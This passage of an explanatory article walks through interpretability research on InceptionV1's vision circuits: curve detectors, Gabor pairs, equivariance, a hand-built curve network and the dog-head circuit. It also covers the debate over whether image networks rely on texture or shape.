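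Here is a simplified grid with invented numbers. It connects an early detector for small arches, shaped like the top of a circle, to a later detector for larger arches:

```
 0     0.2   0.3   0.2   0
 0.3   0    -0.1   0     0.3
 0    -0.1  -0.1  -0.1   0
 0     0     0     0     0
 0     0     0     0     0
```

The positive weights form an arch. Suppose a large arch in the image gives the early detector an activation of 10 in each of these five cells and zero elsewhere. These activations then add 10 × 1.3 = 13 to the later neuron's pre-activation. If the arch lies one step lower, the early detector fires in cells with weights of 0, 0, −0.1, 0 and 0, so it adds −1. The network still detects this lower arch, because the kernel slides over the image and adds 13 at the next position down.

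A five-by-five neuron in mixed3b has 256 such grids, one for each neuron in mixed3a. The researchers ranked the grids by overall strength, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and started with the strongest. They labelled each grid with the optimised image of the earlier neuron because, as Olah said in his talk, a picture is easier to remember than a number such as 4b:409 and more informative. They did not claim that the picture captured everything the neuron does. The doubts about optimised images still apply here, because people will misread every grid labelled with a misleading picture.

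The advantage of studying the weights is that they help determine a neuron's response to every possible image. If a curve detector also responded strongly to something unrelated, such as cat whiskers, some earlier neurons that help detect whiskers should have strong weights to it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of such a second cause in the curve detectors' weights. They also say they didn't understand what many of the smaller weights do, so this argument covers only the large ones.

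### Multiplying out two layers

A narrow layer of 32 neurons lies between mixed3a and the curve detectors in mixed3b, so the researchers displayed the product of the two sets of weights. Let $V_{c,m}$ be the weight from neuron $c$ in mixed3a to narrow neuron $m$, and let $U_{m,k}(i,j)$ be the five-by-five weights from there to curve detector $k$. The entries of each grid are then

$$W_{c,k}(i,j) = \sum_{m} V_{c,m}\,U_{m,k}(i,j)$$

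*Visualizing Weights* calls these expanded weights. The researchers computed them by replacing every nonlinear step with the closest linear one and taking the gradient through the layers. They preferred to skip the narrow layer because it squeezes so much information into so few neurons that many respond to several unrelated things.

Expanding the weights can also make a neuron easier to understand. For example, neuron 3b:208 responds to black and white in the centre of its field. Its strongest inputs in mixed3a are neurons that compare black and white with colour, and their combined effect isn't obvious. When the researchers multiplied the weights out to conv2d2, one layer further back, they found that the inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

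The approximation leaves out the ReLU in the narrow layer, so a negative expanded weight may overstate how strongly one neuron can inhibit another. Suppose a narrow neuron has a weight of 1 from a curve detector and −1 from a texture detector, and a weight of 2 to a later neuron. The expanded weights are 2 for the curve detector and −2 for the texture detector. If the curve detector's activation is 5 and the texture detector's is 3, the real network and the approximation both give 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. If the curve detector's activation is 0 instead, the approximation gives −6, but the ReLU sets the narrow neuron's −3 to zero, so the real contribution is zero. The texture detector can cancel the excitation from the curve detector, but it can't inhibit the later neuron any further.

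Expanding weights over many layers also gives patterns that nobody has explained. For example, the expanded weights from conv2d1 to neuron 3b:268 form smooth, rounded shapes that the researchers compared to diagrams of electron orbitals. This smoothness is typical, but they weren't sure how to interpret it.

### Edges, whichever side is dark

Most of the 64 neurons in conv2d0 are either colour contrast detectors, which respond to one colour on one side and an opposing colour on the other, or Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative, that fades out towards its borders. In its simplest form, its weights are

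$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\,\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{2\pi\,(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)}{\lambda} + \varphi\Bigr)$$

where $\theta$ sets the orientation of the stripes, $\lambda$ is the width of one positive and one negative stripe together, $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch, and $\varphi$ shifts the stripes sideways. Filters like these appear in the first layer of almost every network trained on photographs.

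The first-layer weights in InceptionV1 are rather messy, probably because the gradient didn't reach the earliest layers very well during training. The network predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which make deep networks easier to train. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show the first layer of a later version of InceptionV1 instead, because its weights are cleaner. They think batch normalisation is probably why.

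The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are the negatives of each other, which means their values of $\varphi$ in the formula differ by 180 degrees. A single filter detects an edge only at some offsets. It fires when the bright parts of the image fall on its positive stripes, but when they fall on its negative stripes, the weighted sum is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. The opposite filter fires in exactly those cases.

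Conv2d1 combines the two filters. It uses one-by-one kernels, so each pair of neurons has a single weight instead of a grid. Many of its neurons are complex Gabor detectors, which respond to an edge in a certain orientation but depend much less on its exact position or which side is dark. They get positive weights from several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including ones with the dark and light sides swapped.

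Two pixels are enough to show how this works. Let the brightnesses be $x_1$ and $x_2$. One filter has weights (1, −1), the other has (−1, 1), and the next neuron adds their activations:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Filter (1, −1) after ReLU | Filter (−1, 1) after ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is $\max(0, x_1-x_2) + \max(0, x_2-x_1) = |x_1 - x_2|$, which is the contrast between the two pixels, whichever is brighter. No single neuron could compute this directly from the pixels. If a neuron is silent when both pixels are dark and fires when either one alone is bright, it must fire even more when both are bright. The network therefore has to detect the two cases separately and then combine them. The researchers call this pattern a union over cases, and they found it again in much higher layers.

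A pair of opposite filters still fails to respond to stripes at some positions. Suppose the stripes in the image match those in the filters, and we slide them sideways by an angle $\varphi$, where 360 degrees is a full cycle of stripes. The pair's combined response is proportional to $|\cos\varphi|$, which falls to zero after a quarter of a cycle. If the neuron also adds a second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, the total is proportional to $|\cos\varphi| + |\sin\varphi|$, which stays between 1 and about 1.41. This idealised case shows why several filters in the same orientation make a neuron less sensitive to position. Neuroscientists have long known of cells in the visual cortex with a similar tolerance, called complex cells.

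Expanded weights are also misleading in the two-pixel example. The expanded weight from the first pixel is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and the second pixel's is also zero, so the neuron appears to ignore both. *Visualizing Weights* describes a real example, neuron 3b:345, which detects boundaries. It responds to a change from coarse to fine texture or from fine to coarse. Fine texture two layers back excites it in some contexts and inhibits it in others, and the two effects cancel in the expanded weights. To find such cases, the researchers suggest looking at the gradient for particular images, or at the largest gradient that any image can produce.

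### Lines and tiny curves

Conv2d2 has three-by-three kernels, so its neurons can combine edges at neighbouring positions. About a quarter of its 192 neurons are line detectors, which respond best to a single longer line. Others detect tiny curves, corners or lines that spread apart, and one detects a very small circle.

A simple detector for horizontal lines could take its input from a horizontal edge detector, with a weight of 1 in each of the three cells in the middle row of its grid, weights of zero elsewhere, and a bias of −6. If the edge detector has an activation of 5 wherever it fires, a line through all three cells gives 15 − 6 = 9. A short edge in only one cell gives 5 − 6 = −1, so the neuron doesn't fire. The real neurons are less strict and respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape.

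A neuron that detects a tiny arch needs input from several edge detectors in different orientations. Its grid for rising edges has positive weights on the left, the grid for horizontal edges has them at the top in the middle, and the grid for falling edges has them on the right. The short Gabor segments that make up each curve are still visible in the optimised images for such neurons.

The weights also show how the network starts to use colour to detect lines. According to Olah and colleagues, a change of colour across a line excites the line detector, whatever the two colours are, while a change of colour along the line inhibits it. The border between a red shape and a green background can therefore excite the detector even where the two are equally bright.

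### Curves built from smaller curves

The early curve detectors in mixed3a and the full curve detectors in mixed3b repeat the same construction at a larger scale. Edges arranged end to end make lines, and lines and tiny curves arranged along an arc make larger curves. At each step, the positive weights lie where the smaller shape would be tangent to the larger one, touching it and pointing in the same direction at that point. For the arch detector, a horizontal line counts as evidence at the top of the arch but not halfway down the side.

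Olah and colleagues found that when an early and a full curve detector have the same orientation, the weights connecting them form a curve of positive values surrounded by small negative values or zeros, much like the invented grid above. So the full detector responds to small curves at each point along a larger one. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on one side. We should expect this because a large arch changes direction from one end to the other, so a small arch tilted to the left fits the large arch's left side better.

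Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve. These weights probably help explain why the detectors in mixed3b, unlike those in mixed3a, have no echoes (weak responses to curves rotated by 180 degrees). Take one cell on the arc, with a weight of 0.3 from the early arch detector and −0.2 from the early detector for upside-down arches. Suppose that each early detector has an activation of 10 for its own shape and 2 for the opposite one:

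- For an arch, the cell contributes 10 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.6.
- For an upside-down arch touching the same cell, it contributes 2 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.4.

The negative weight makes the upside-down arch inhibit the neuron. Without that weight, the arch would contribute 0.6 and might weakly excite the neuron. The inhibition fits the results from photographs, where curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative pre-activations in 3b:379.

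### The same weights, rotated

Nobody could easily check the ten curve detectors if each worked in its own way. But when researchers compared the detectors' weights, they saw nearly the same pattern each time, turned to match the neuron's preferred orientation. Rotating the invented grid by a quarter turn clockwise gives the weights for a curve that bulges to the right:

```
 0     0     0     0.3   0
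 0     0    -0.1   0     0.2
 0     0    -0.1  -0.1   0.3
 0     0    -0.1   0     0.2
 0     0     0     0.3   0
```

The grid now has to come from a different earlier neuron as well, the early detector for small curves that bulge to the right. Both neurons and the grid between them turn by the same angle. If $a$ is the orientation of the earlier neuron, $b$ is that of the later one, $p$ is a position in the grid and $R_\theta$ rotates positions by the angle $\theta$, then

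$$W_{a+\theta,\;b+\theta}(R_\theta\,p) = W_{a,b}(p)$$

So the weights depend on the difference between the two orientations, not on the orientations themselves. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early and four full curve detectors, each set spaced at right angles, with 16 grids of weights between the two sets. The four grids between matching orientations are excitatory, those between opposite orientations are inhibitory, and within each group the pattern rotates from one grid to the next.

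The researchers call this property equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output, or $f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ in some set. Here $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ is the list of the curve detectors' activations at one point, and $g$ is a rotation around that point. Suppose ten detectors are spaced 36 degrees apart and their activations are (9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3). Rotating the image by 36 degrees moves each activation to the next detector, which gives (3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

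A convolutional network has this property for horizontal and vertical shifts because its designers made it apply the same weights at every position. It learned the rotated copies during training, without any such built-in rule for rotation, presumably because curves occur in all directions in photographs and detecting each of them is useful.

InceptionV1 also has neurons that detect the same feature in different sizes or hues. Its circle detectors come in several sizes, usually small in early layers and large in later ones. Its detectors for a spot of one colour surrounded by another come in many hues, and the weights between them depend on the difference in hue. A later neuron gets positive weights from earlier ones with the same hue, negative weights from those with a slightly different hue, and weights near zero from those with a very different one. Other neurons detect one colour next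 to its opposite. For these, moving the hue halfway round the colour wheel swaps the two colours, which is equivalent to rotating the image by 180 degrees. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs of neurons become more common than rotated copies.

Equivariance reduces how much researchers have to understand, by a factor of about 50 in the curve circuit. Olah and colleagues compare it to finding the same function copied throughout a computer program, since a programmer only has to understand that function once.

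But the copies aren't exact. A square grid matches itself only after quarter turns, so a rotation by any other angle is at best approximate. The ten curve detectors are also not evenly spaced. Olah and colleagues chose their four examples for clean weights and regular spacing, to make the pattern easier to see. They warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which someone who studies only the shared pattern will miss.

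Olah and colleagues also tried to test their understanding with a prediction. Researchers already knew how to build equivariant networks by forcing the weights for rotated copies to be equal. Olah and colleagues trained such a network, roughly inspired by InceptionV1, on ImageNet. Half of its neurons had 16 rotated copies each, and the other half had to respond the same way to an image at any angle. The network classified photographs very badly because they had not tried to tune it. Its mixed3b layer still contained counterparts of several rotated families in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors and some neurons that detect fur parting in a particular direction.

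The researchers call this a non-trivial prediction and a good confirmation. It is some evidence that the families reflect something about photographs and not just an accident of one training run. But the network's design guaranteed the rotated copies, so only the choice of features could have been surprising. The researchers had already seen curve detectors in several other networks, so finding them in another was less surprising. They also judged from pictures whether features were counterparts, so the result is little evidence about whether the weights that build the features are the same.

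### A network with weights set by hand

The strongest test of the account was to build a curve detector from it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial network that Chris Olah made and Nick Cammarata extended for the article. Olah chose the weights himself, without training the network or copying weights from InceptionV1. This is like a clean-room reimplementation in software, where programmers rewrite a program from a description of what it does, without using the original code.

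The artificial network has hundreds of neurons in five layers and around 50,000 parameters, less than 1 per cent of InceptionV1's 6.8 million. Olah wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights. Equivariance must have made this much easier, since a program can take one pattern and rotate it for each member of a family. The network follows the steps described above: Gabor filters build simple lines, simple lines build longer lines and early curves, and the longer lines and early curves build full curves.

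To compare the artificial neurons with the natural ones, the researchers drew curves with different radii and orientations and measured how strongly each kind of neuron responded. The artificial curve neurons approximated the natural ones across the range tested. *Zoom In* had already reported that the handwritten weights "significantly mimic the original curve detectors". Both descriptions are qualitative, so they establish that the two kinds of neuron have similar preferences but not how large the differences are.

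This is much harder than correctly predicting the effect of cutting one large weight. A vague account, such as "the network combines edges into curves", isn't enough to set the 50,000 weights. To write the program, Olah had to decide where each weight should be positive or negative and how strong it should be relative to the others. An error in any of the main steps would have carried over into every later layer. The result therefore shows that the algorithm works and that at least one person understood it well enough to write it down.

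Many different programs can respond to curves in a similar way, so the handwritten network's responses alone don't show that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm. For example, a program that fits circles to the edges in an image might produce a similar plot of radius against orientation without having anything like an early curve detector. The evidence connecting the two networks comes from InceptionV1's weights, where the researchers could see curves of positive weights, inhibition from opposite orientations, and the same pattern rotating through the family. Together, the responses and the weights make a good case that this algorithm is a large part of what the real neurons compute, much better than either would alone.

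The comparison with drawn curves also leaves out much of what the real neurons can do. InceptionV1's curve detectors are robust to changes in colour and texture, but the handwritten ones have little of this robustness. The gap is substantial because curves in photographs rarely appear as clean lines on a plain background, and finding them anyway is much of what makes curve detection difficult. Cammarata studied how this robustness develops in InceptionV1 as its shape detectors gradually take in more colour and texture information from layer to layer.

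A stricter test would be to replace the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 with the handwritten ones and measure how many photographs the network still classifies correctly. Later layers would receive the artificial activations on real photographs, with their shadows, textures and clutter. The handwritten detectors cope badly with colour and texture, so accuracy would probably drop at least a little. Comparing this drop with the drop from deleting the curve detectors would show how much of their useful function the account explains.

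### The small weights

Even for the neurons they studied most, the researchers looked closely at only a small part of the weights. Their published diagrams of the first five layers show each neuron's weights from the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the previous layer. For a neuron in mixed3b, this leaves out 206 of the 256 grids of weights. *Visualizing Weights* says that looking at the rest becomes impractical at some point, and that nobody knows how much of the explanation is missing without them.

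It's tempting to ignore small weights, but there are so many of them that they can add up. Suppose a neuron has 6,400 expanded weights, of which 20 have a size of 0.3 and the other 6,380 have a size of 0.01. How important the small ones appear depends on the measure:

| Measure | 20 large weights | 6,380 small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of sizes | 6 | 63.8 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 1.34 | 0.80 |

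The first row gives the largest possible effect if every input has an activation of 1 and all the contributions have the same sign. The second row gives the typical variation if the inputs vary independently by about 1. In that case, the small weights produce less variation than the large ones, but still more than half as much. Real activations are neither independent nor all equal, and many are zero on any one image, so the true effect has to be measured. The invented numbers only show that the small weights' effect can't be assumed to be negligible.

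Some of the small weights may do nothing useful and remain because training does little to remove harmless weights. In mixed3b, others may be a side effect of the narrow layer. A curve detector has only 25 × 32 = 800 weights of its own, and multiplying these by the weights into the narrow layer produces all 6,400 numbers. At each position, the 256 expanded weights are a mixture of 32 fixed patterns shared by all the neurons in the five-by-five branch. A curve detector therefore generally can't have a large weight from one early curve without also having small weights from other neurons. This would explain why many small weights exist, but it wouldn't show whether they affect the neuron's behaviour.

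Alternatively, the small weights might carry features that nobody has recognised. *Visualizing Weights* takes this possibility seriously because polysemantic neurons suggest that the small weights could be important in subtle ways. It became more plausible when Gorton later found additional curve detectors that single neurons don't reveal. If the network spreads a curve feature over several neurons, it also spreads the weights that build it, so someone who studies one neuron at a time might see only a few small, unexplained weights in each.

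The researchers dealt with many weights at once by grouping them. Factorisation methods can summarise a neuron's inputs as a few components, each a group of earlier neurons with similar spatial patterns of weights. These components often account for most of the variation. But a component can mix unrelated things, and ReLU acts on neurons, not on components, which makes it harder to work out what the network does with the components. If each neuron has its own set of components, it is also harder to connect the explanations of different neurons.

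A more radical solution is to train networks with few weights to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forcing most of the weights to be zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed the parts that a given task didn't need. The remaining circuits often contained neurons for natural concepts, with a few connections that were straightforward to interpret. This avoids the problem of small weights in new networks, but not in existing ones such as InceptionV1, and *Visualizing Weights* had warned in 2021 that drawing conclusions about ordinary networks from sparse ones was speculative.

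## From simple shapes to dog heads and cars

Neurons in the layers after mixed3b combine its curve detectors with other simple detectors to detect circles, heads and cars. The weights that build curve detectors explain very little of how the network distinguishes a husky from a car, so researchers also tried to read the weights of these later neurons, although it is harder to be sure what each one detects.

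### Circles, boundaries and fur

A circle detector gets positive weights from curve detectors in every orientation, each in a different part of its grid. Arches excite it at the top, curves that bulge to the right excite it on the right, and so on round the circle. Suppose four curve detectors each contribute 3 when their curve is in the right place, and the bias is −8. A full circle gives 12 − 8 = 4 and three quarters of a circle gives 9 − 8 = 1, but a semicircle gives 6 − 8 = −2, which is too low for the neuron to fire. Each curve detector prefers one orientation, but the circle detector responds the same way however the image is rotated.

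If the arches have to be at the bottom instead, and the other curves also swap sides, the neuron responds to curves that bulge towards the middle, a shape the researchers call an evolute. Olah and colleagues found that the network repeats these constructions at different sizes. Tiny curves in conv2d2 form small circles in mixed3a, and large curves in mixed3b form large circles and evolutes in mixed4a.

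Some of the small-circle detectors in mixed3a also respond to eyes. At this stage, an eye differs little from a small circle, because each neuron in mixed3a depends on a square of the image at most 59 pixels wide. Its response can't depend on whether the circle is in a face unless the face is very small.

Other neurons perform different logical operations with the same kind of weighted sum. The circle detector is close to an AND, because it needs most of its inputs at once. A black-and-white detector in mixed3a is a NOT, because almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors. With a bias of 2 and a weight of −1 from each colour detector, it outputs 2 when no colour is present, and a single colour detector with an activation of 3 is enough to reduce its output to 0.

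Boundary detectors in mixed3b use several cues to respond to the edge of an object. One cue is a change of colour. Another comes from the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. The texture cue is useful because a camera focused on a dog often blurs the background. Even if a grey dog stands on grey pavement, the change from sharp fur to blurred stone can reveal the dog's edge.

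When the researchers factorised the weights of six high-low frequency detectors, two components explained much of the pattern. One was a group of earlier neurons for fine texture, and the other was a group for coarse texture. Each detector gets positive weights from the fine-texture group on one side and from the coarse-texture group on the other, and this arrangement rotates from one detector to the next. A boundary detector then forms another union over cases by combining detectors that face opposite ways, because the object could be on either side of the boundary.

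Someone who looked only at optimised images and photographs might mistake a boundary detector for another edge or curve detector. The researchers could tell them apart by reading the weights.

The network builds fur detectors in a similar way. Neurons in mixed3a respond to fur-like texture running in a certain direction. Oriented fur detectors in mixed3b combine several of these neurons so that the directions converge. They respond to fur that parts like a person's hair, so they detect a mixture of texture and shape. The researchers thought this circuit was probably quite specific to ImageNet, which has many pictures of dogs.

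These examples are among the clearest in the layer. Many other neurons in mixed3b respond to some part of an animal's body but also to many other things, and the researchers found them difficult to describe. They had studied a few neurons in great detail and others for only a few minutes.

### Wheels below, windows above

In mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, number 447. It gets positive weights from window detectors at the top of its grid and from wheel detectors at the bottom. Here is a simplified version with three rows and invented weights:

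| Row of the grid | Weight from window detector | Weight from wheel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose both detectors have an activation of 10 wherever they fire. An upright car has its windows in the top row and its wheels in the bottom row, so it contributes 5 + 5 = 10. An upside-down car has the same parts but contributes −2 − 2 = −4. A neuron that ignored position would respond equally to both.

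The real neuron has a grid of weights for each of over 500 neurons in mixed4b, which is too many to take in at once. *Visualizing Weights* describes a way to summarise them. At each position in the grid, the weights form a list with one number for each earlier neuron. This list is a direction, so researchers can optimise an image for it as they would for a single neuron. Doing this for every position gives a grid of small pictures, which for the car neuron broadly show windows above wheels. The method works poorly if one position responds to several very different things, because a single picture may show only one of them or a confusing mixture.

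Left-right position also matters. Olah and colleagues describe mirrored neurons that respond to a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite such a neuron on the person's side and inhibit it on the other. Other neurons, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse. A neuron that detected only whether a person and a dog were both present would not need these opposite weights.

Unexpectedly, the layer after the car neuron represents cars in neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than in another neuron for cars alone.

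### Two pathways for a dog's head

About a hundred of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet challenge are dog breeds, so it isn't surprising that InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. The best-known circuit among them detects a dog's head whether it faces left or right. It spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c, and Olah and colleagues drew it with 14 neurons.

The circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. They run in parallel over three layers, and at each step the neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Later neurons get positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. These neurons again compute a union over cases, but the cases are now whole heads instead of edges with opposite contrast.

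A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let $l$ be the evidence for a head facing left and $r$ the evidence for one facing right. The two pathways and the final neuron compute

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}(l-r), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(r-l), \qquad \text{output} = L + R$$

The alternative is a neuron that ignores the direction and simply adds up all the evidence, $l + r$:

| Image | $l$ | $r$ | $L$ | $R$ | $L+R$ | $l+r$ |
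|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jumble of parts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both designs detect a normal head facing either way. They differ when an image contains equal evidence for both directions, such as eyes, snouts and fur scattered at random. The simple sum is highest for this jumble, which looks least like a dog. In the other design, the two pathways cancel each other and the output is zero. This behavior is called XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true.

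Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties, because the inhibition may be weaker than in this example. Suppose each pathway subtracts only a fraction $k$ of the evidence for the other direction. A normal head still gives 1, and the jumble gives $2(1-k)$. If $k$ is 0.8, the jumble gives 0.4, but if $k$ is 0.3, it gives 1.4 and excites the neuron more than a normal head does. So how well the circuit rejects a jumble depends on the size of the negative weights between the pathways as well as their sign.

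Despite the inhibition, the network can also detect two dogs that face each other if their heads are far enough apart. The weights connect only nearby positions, so each head can excite its own pathway without inhibiting the other's.

The pathways also use position. Some neurons respond to a head with a neck attached. When a dog faces left, its head is to the left of its neck, so the neuron for left-facing dogs has positive weights from the left-facing head detector on the left side of its grid. A head on the wrong side doesn't excite it. The neuron for right-facing dogs has the reverse arrangement. The network therefore responds to how parts fit together, at least for heads and necks.

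Position matters again when the pathways join. Most of a dog's head is to the right of its snout when it faces left, and to the left when it faces right. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights from the two pathways extend from the centre of the grid in different directions, so that the snouts can meet at the same point. Their later article on symmetry shows these weights as mirror images. The final neuron can then respond at about the same place relative to the snout, whichever way the dog faces.

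Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this design. The network could have detected heads in any pose by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. That seems much easier to learn than the two pathways, which need several specialised neurons in each of several layers, with weights of the right sign in the right places. Training rewards only correct labels, and the simpler design would usually produce them because photographs rarely contain dog parts in the wrong arrangement.

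But training could have built the circuit gradually. A detector for left-facing heads is useful even without its mirror image, and each improvement to either pathway could reduce errors a little. This makes the result less mysterious, though it doesn't explain why training didn't produce the simpler design.

### How the evidence compares with that for curves

The evidence for the dog-head circuit comes from optimised images, photographs and the pattern of the main weights. One neuron responds to heads in any pose. Its optimised image has impossible geometry but shows which parts the neuron responds to, and the photographs that excite the neuron support this reading. Olah and colleagues considered the image and photographs together quite a strong argument.

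The evidence that some neurons detect curves is much stronger. Researchers labelled photographs without knowing how strongly the neurons had responded to them, drew curves with controlled properties, measured tuning curves, and built a version of the curve detectors by hand to compare with the original. Olah and colleagues suggested that a three-dimensional model could supply pictures of dog heads from different angles, but acknowledged that some of these methods take a lot of effort for more abstract features. They thought arguments based on the weights would still be easy to apply.

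The weights in higher layers are just as easy to obtain, but harder to interpret. The inputs to a curve detector respond to lines and small curves, which anyone can draw and test, whereas the inputs to a head detector are other complicated neurons, which researchers identified mostly from pictures. If researchers label one of these neurons a snout detector but it actually detects brown fur, their explanation of the head detector is wrong, even though the weights are the same.

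Olah and colleagues also mention in a note that parts of heads influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right ones. If these direct pathways are strong, they could undo the circuit's selectivity for normal heads. In the simplified circuit, suppose a direct pathway adds $d(l + r)$ to the output. A normal head now gives $1 + d$ and a jumble gives $2d$. If $d$ is 0.2, the head gives 1.2 and the jumble 0.4, so the final neuron still responds much more strongly to the head. If $d$ is 2, the head gives 3 and the jumble gives 4, so the neuron responds more strongly to the jumble even though both original pathways work as described.

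They planned to return to the circuit in a future article and test their explanation by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles Distill lists in the Circuits thread does this. The December 2020 article on symmetry briefly returns to the circuit and shows its mirrored weights, but doesn't edit them.

Such a test could check several predictions of this explanation. Removing the inhibition between the pathways should make the final neuron respond more to jumbled parts but change its response to normal heads much less. Flipping the grid of a head-with-neck neuron from left to right should make it respond to heads on the wrong side. Cutting the left-facing pathway should weaken the response to heads that face left but not to heads that face right, and the size of the drop would show how much of the signal takes the direct route.

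### Fur or the arrangement of parts

Even if the dog-head circuit works as described, the network might recognise dogs mostly by their fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used images whose shape and texture suggest different objects to challenge the common assumption that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining simple shapes into complex ones, much as in the circuits above.

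They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 categories. Using style transfer, a technique that applies the texture of one picture to the contents of another, they made 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only original pictures that all four of their main networks classified correctly, and excluded combinations whose shape and texture came from the same category. For each network, they calculated the share of shape answers, $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that matched the shape and $n_t$ is the number that matched the texture.

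| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet has the same design as InceptionV1, but the weights came from a public collection and may not be the ones the circuits researchers studied. GoogLeNet's output matched the texture more than twice as often as the shape.

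Geirhos and colleagues also report results for networks whose final neurons each depend on only a small square of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 86.4 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. These networks can't check whether a distant head and leg belong together, so most ImageNet photographs can be classified without that check.

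The preference for texture depends on the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose from 22 to 81 per cent. The texture of a repainted photograph no longer helps identify the object, so the network had to rely more on shape.

Later researchers questioned how much the original test measured texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of outline. The "bottle" texture, for example, showed many bottles. Style transfer also spread the texture across the background, so it covered more of the image than the object did. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which could have encouraged them to choose by shape.

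Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To remove texture, they smoothed the image while preserving strong edges. To remove shape, they cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy without texture, and 83 per cent when they shuffled nine squares, each about 75 pixels wide. With 36 squares, each about 37 pixels wide, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape, not texture.

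This fits much of what the circuits researchers found. A large part of a curve or a small head fits into a square 75 pixels wide, but much less of it fits into a square half that width. The result gives less support to the idea of circuits that depend on larger arrangements, since shuffling the larger squares did little harm. However, a ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they may have contained enough evidence to remain recognizable after losing one kind of it. Shuffling smaller squares also adds more false edges, which may account for part of the drop. The study didn't include InceptionV1.

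Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another problem with the 2018 test. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they recognised only 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures in the 2018 images. With a restricted set of answers, they recognised 20 and 30 per cent. The share of shape answers was therefore about 16 per cent with all classes available and 40 per cent with the restricted set, but the networks recognised more textures than shapes in both cases.

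Kim and colleagues made images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and convolutional networks recognised 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures. Networks trained on ImageNet can therefore recognise many objects from shape alone. The figures don't show how networks classify typical photographs, because the researchers chose categories that people can easily recognise by shape or by texture.

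Olah and colleagues knew of the 2018 results when they described the dog-head circuit, and replied that many of the sceptical papers were more nuanced than people thought. They also said the debate lacked clear language to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that usually accompanies the object. The weights can help distinguish the two, because a neuron that detected only fur would not need separate left and right pathways, or need the head to be on a particular side of the neck.

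However, a network can contain a working shape circuit and still classify images mostly by texture. For example, if shape detectors add 2 to the "cat" score for the cat with elephant skin, and skin detectors add 5 to the "elephant" score, the network classifies the image as an elephant even though its shape detectors correctly detected a cat. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that deeper layers contain shape information that networks don't consistently use to classify images.

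The 2018 test measures the network's answers, and the circuit diagram describes some of the calculations that might contribute to them. To connect the two, researchers would have to measure how much the dog-head neurons change the scores for the dog classes. They could set these neurons' outputs to zero, separately do the same with an equal number of fur detectors, and compare how many dogs the network still classifies correctly in each case.

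## Whether other networks and brains contain the same detectors

The circuits described so far all come from InceptionV1. If networks mostly learned their own detectors, researchers would have to start again with each new one. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could still be worthwhile in that case, but that researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. If the same features form everywhere, they thought, researchers could instead catalogue them in something like a periodic table.

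### What would count as the same detector

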